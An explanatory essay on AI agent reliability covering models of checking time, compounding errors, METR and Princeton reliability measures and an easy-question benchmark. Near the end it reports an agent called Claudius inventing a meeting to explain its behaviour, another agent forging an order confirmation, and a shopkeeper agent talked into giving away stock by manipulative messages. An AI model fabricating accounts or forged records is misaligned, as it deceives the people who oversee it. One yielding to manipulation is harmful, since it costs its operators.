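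The model is crude. It assumes that a failed attempt must be redone entirely, which is too pessimistic for some tasks. Failed attempts often contain usable work, as METR found when it estimated the time needed to repair an agent's code. The model also assumes that a checker misses only one failure in ten, which may be too optimistic, especially for polished work like the bathroom picture that didn't match its own 3D model.

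### Trusting an agent too soon

Lijo describes two analysts who each use AI to draft a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the figures, corrects two of them and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft without checking it and finishes in six minutes, but somebody will eventually have to deal with the two wrong figures.

Lijo's mathematical model estimates how much time users lose by trusting an AI too much. Suppose a wrong figure takes five minutes on average to find and 10 to fix, but 600 if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. If the AI is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time and the user believes it makes a tenth as many mistakes as it does, the user checks less and appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but ends up 33.5 minutes worse off once the extra mistakes come to light.

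These are predictions from assumptions, and Lijo tested them only on an AI reviewer. The reviewer had to check nine figures in briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafter made mistakes at a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none. Companies that use one agent to supervise another could have the same problem. People may plausibly behave the same way, since the developers in METR's trial overestimated how much help they were getting.

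### Do errors compound?

People who build agents also warn that small errors compound over a long task. At 95% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake is 0.95^20, or about 36%. tianpan.co's *The Compound Accuracy Problem* (2026) uses this to explain why an agent that seems accurate fails so often once customers use it. Fortune (2025) quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, comparing a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps to compound interest.

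Taken literally, Hassabis's example gives an agent less than one chance in a billion billion of success. Yet GPT-6 Astra reportedly finishes about half of the tasks that take a person a week. If such a task has 1,000 steps, the agent must avoid a lasting mistake on about 99.93% of the steps, so it either rarely makes errors or repairs most of them.

The formula assumes that agents never correct their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of its steps but notices and corrects four out of five, only 1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) compared failed runs by an older and a newer version of GPT-4 and found that the newer one was much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them.

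The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half its tasks and gets 10% of the steps wrong in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 95%, but it finishes 56% of the 20-step tasks, because the errors are concentrated in tasks it would mostly fail anyway. Errors that cluster like this make the true success rate higher than the formula's result, and the formula already treats errors as unrecoverable. Both points weaken tianpan.co's argument that the result is optimistic because real errors are neither independent nor recoverable.

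The philosopher Toby Ord used METR's data to propose, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), that an agent's risk of failure stays constant as a task goes on. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task got longer by a fixed amount, its half-life. With GPT-5's 50% horizon as its half-life, its chance of success on an eight-hour task would be about 9%, whereas METR's fitted curve gives 26%. Ord has since concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

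*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve of success rate against task length can't establish how the risk of failure changes during a task. The long tasks an agent completes are mostly ones that were easy for it, so success can fall slowly with length even if the risk within every task is constant or rising. Running the same tasks several times gives more information. If failure were a matter of chance at each step, an agent would often pass a task on one try and fail it on the next. But Zhao notes that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% if the tries had been independent. Some of this agreement may come from running the tries together on the same equipment.

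Zhao's estimates, which depend on several untestable assumptions, suggest that the risk may even rise during a task for five of the leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the results differ depending on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao thinks experiments with the same task at several lengths are needed to settle the question.

The 36% is therefore a poor prediction of any particular agent's success rate, but a better guide to work in which nothing reveals a mistake. An agent can see that something is wrong when its code doesn't run, but nothing alerts it when it invents a figure in a spreadsheet. METR found in 2025 that agents still struggled in messier settings without clear feedback, and much office work is like that.

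### Reliability as a separate measure

The Princeton group's case that agents are dangerous rests on measuring reliability separately from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and split them into 12 measures:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, each time it does a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats.
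- Predictability is whether its stated confidence reveals which tasks it has got right.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is whether it breaks rules and how much harm results.

The researchers tested 15 models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on GAIA, a test of general research tasks, and on the airline tasks in τ-bench, after other researchers had removed the faulty ones. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made tools fail on purpose.

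Agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their average success rate than older models' was. But their confidence didn't always distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and on the GAIA benchmark some of the newest models were worse at this than older ones. Newer models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

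An agent's consistency affects how much time delegation saves. The group's two agents each succeed 70% of the time. If each is given ten one-hour tasks, and a missed failure again adds 120 minutes, the owner of the predictable agent can delegate the seven tasks it does well without checking and do the other three by hand, which takes 194 minutes in all. With the erratic agent, the ten tasks take 316 minutes with checking and 560 without, so leaving it unchecked saves very little time compared with doing all ten by hand.

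The group's headline finding that reliability has barely improved is weak evidence that agents are no closer to working alone. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 models, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the formula for consistent outcomes treats an agent that always fails as perfectly consistent. The least accurate model scored 0.80 on it, and the most accurate scored 0.85. This suits the researchers' aim of a measure that doesn't simply repeat accuracy, but it also means that a model can become far more useful with little change in its consistency score.

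In *New Paper*, a post introducing the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that agents would be fully reliable in three years if the trend in reliability continued in a straight line. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also think that until agents working alone in high-stakes settings are accurate 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, it matters how they fail as well as how often.

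### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers tested how consistently 18 models answer questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related ones.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variations on a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on this measure with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

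Much of that fall is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. So the result mostly shows what a 97% score means for someone who relies on a model repeatedly, rather than revealing a hidden weakness.

Rojas concluded that the best model still gets about one in 13 easy questions wrong. But Kelly and colleagues had kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four tries, so the exam consists of easy questions that models are unusually bad at. The error rate on easy questions in general must be lower. The 92.4% figure is also calculated by family of questions, and a model can fail a whole family with one wrong answer.

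The exam has no tools or long tasks because Kelly and colleagues wanted the results to reflect the models and not the software around them, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. The most relevant finding may be that 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about what is in an image, where extra reasoning helped far less than with text. An agent that works by looking at a screen, or checks a shop floor from photographs as Luna did in San Francisco, depends on being able to interpret images.

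### Are agents overhyped?

The critics had a good case in 2025, when the best agents failed most simulated office tasks and nearly all freelance projects. Marcus's further claim that scores would not rise enough has held up poorly, because scores on both kinds of work have since risen a lot. The critics are still right on the narrower point that a high score on separate tasks doesn't mean an agent can replace an employee. No model has yet met Epoch AI's standard for replacing its own staff.

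Low scores also don't prove that agents are useless, because an agent that usually fails can still save a person time. One that usually succeeds can lose them time if its work takes long enough to check. The percentages critics cite most often leave out the time needed to check the work, as do the most enthusiastic claims for AI.

People succeeded much more often than agents when Wang and colleagues gave both the same tasks. Defenders of agents often reply to critics that people make mistakes too. That is a fair objection to comparing agents with an imaginary employee who never fails, as many reports on TheAgentCompany did. GDPval's calculations also favour people slightly, because they count the time an expert spends reviewing the AI's work but not the time someone would normally spend reviewing a professional's.

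A better comparison would put AI's and people's work through the same blind audit. Lijo suggests reporting the time saved and the extra mistakes that get through, then dividing the first by the second. If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more mistakes per hundred tasks, it is worth using as long as each mistake takes less than 600 minutes to fix. The audit would also show whether AI makes fewer mistakes than people. None of the studies in the grid made this comparison.

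### Are they dangerous to leave alone?

The argument that unsupervised agents are dangerous has held up better, because it never depended on agents failing most of the time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The 90% rows in the table above show the same problem, measured in minutes. A person who reviews a coding assistant's suggestions limits the damage from a bad one, but nobody checks the work of an agent that sends the email or issues the refund itself.

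Success rates are also less informative when the people dealing with an agent are hostile. If an agent gives in to 2% of manipulative messages, independently of one another, someone who sends 140 of them has a 94% chance of getting through at least once. The journalist who talked the newsroom shopkeeper into giving its stock away sent more than 140. A test with cooperative customers won't reveal this weakness.

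The fact that people also make mistakes is a weaker defence of agents when they work without supervision. Employees fall for fraud too, but a company can usually ask them what happened and expect an answer based on memory. Claudius invented a meeting to explain its behaviour, and another of Andon's agents forged an order confirmation. If a company runs the same model in a hundred branches, a trick that works in one will probably work in the others. The company also remains responsible for what its agents do. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its chatbot gave about bereavement fares.

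The stronger reply is that companies can choose a level of supervision between full and none. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real use, as aviation regulators do with aircraft. Limiting what an agent can spend or delete also helps, because a missed failure then does less damage. With a 90% success rate, cutting the time lost to a missed failure from 600 minutes to 120 turned a net loss into a net saving, even though the agent had not improved.

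Lijo's model gives a rough estimate of how much checking would justify removing the checker. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 0.85%, a company would need to check 352 pieces of work and find no mistakes. At ten minutes each, that is about 59 hours. For less important mistakes, a 5% limit would take only 59 clean checks. The results apply only to the kind of task and the model tested, and only if the checker would have caught the mistakes. A company that switches to a new model should at least repeat some of the checks before giving it the same permissions.
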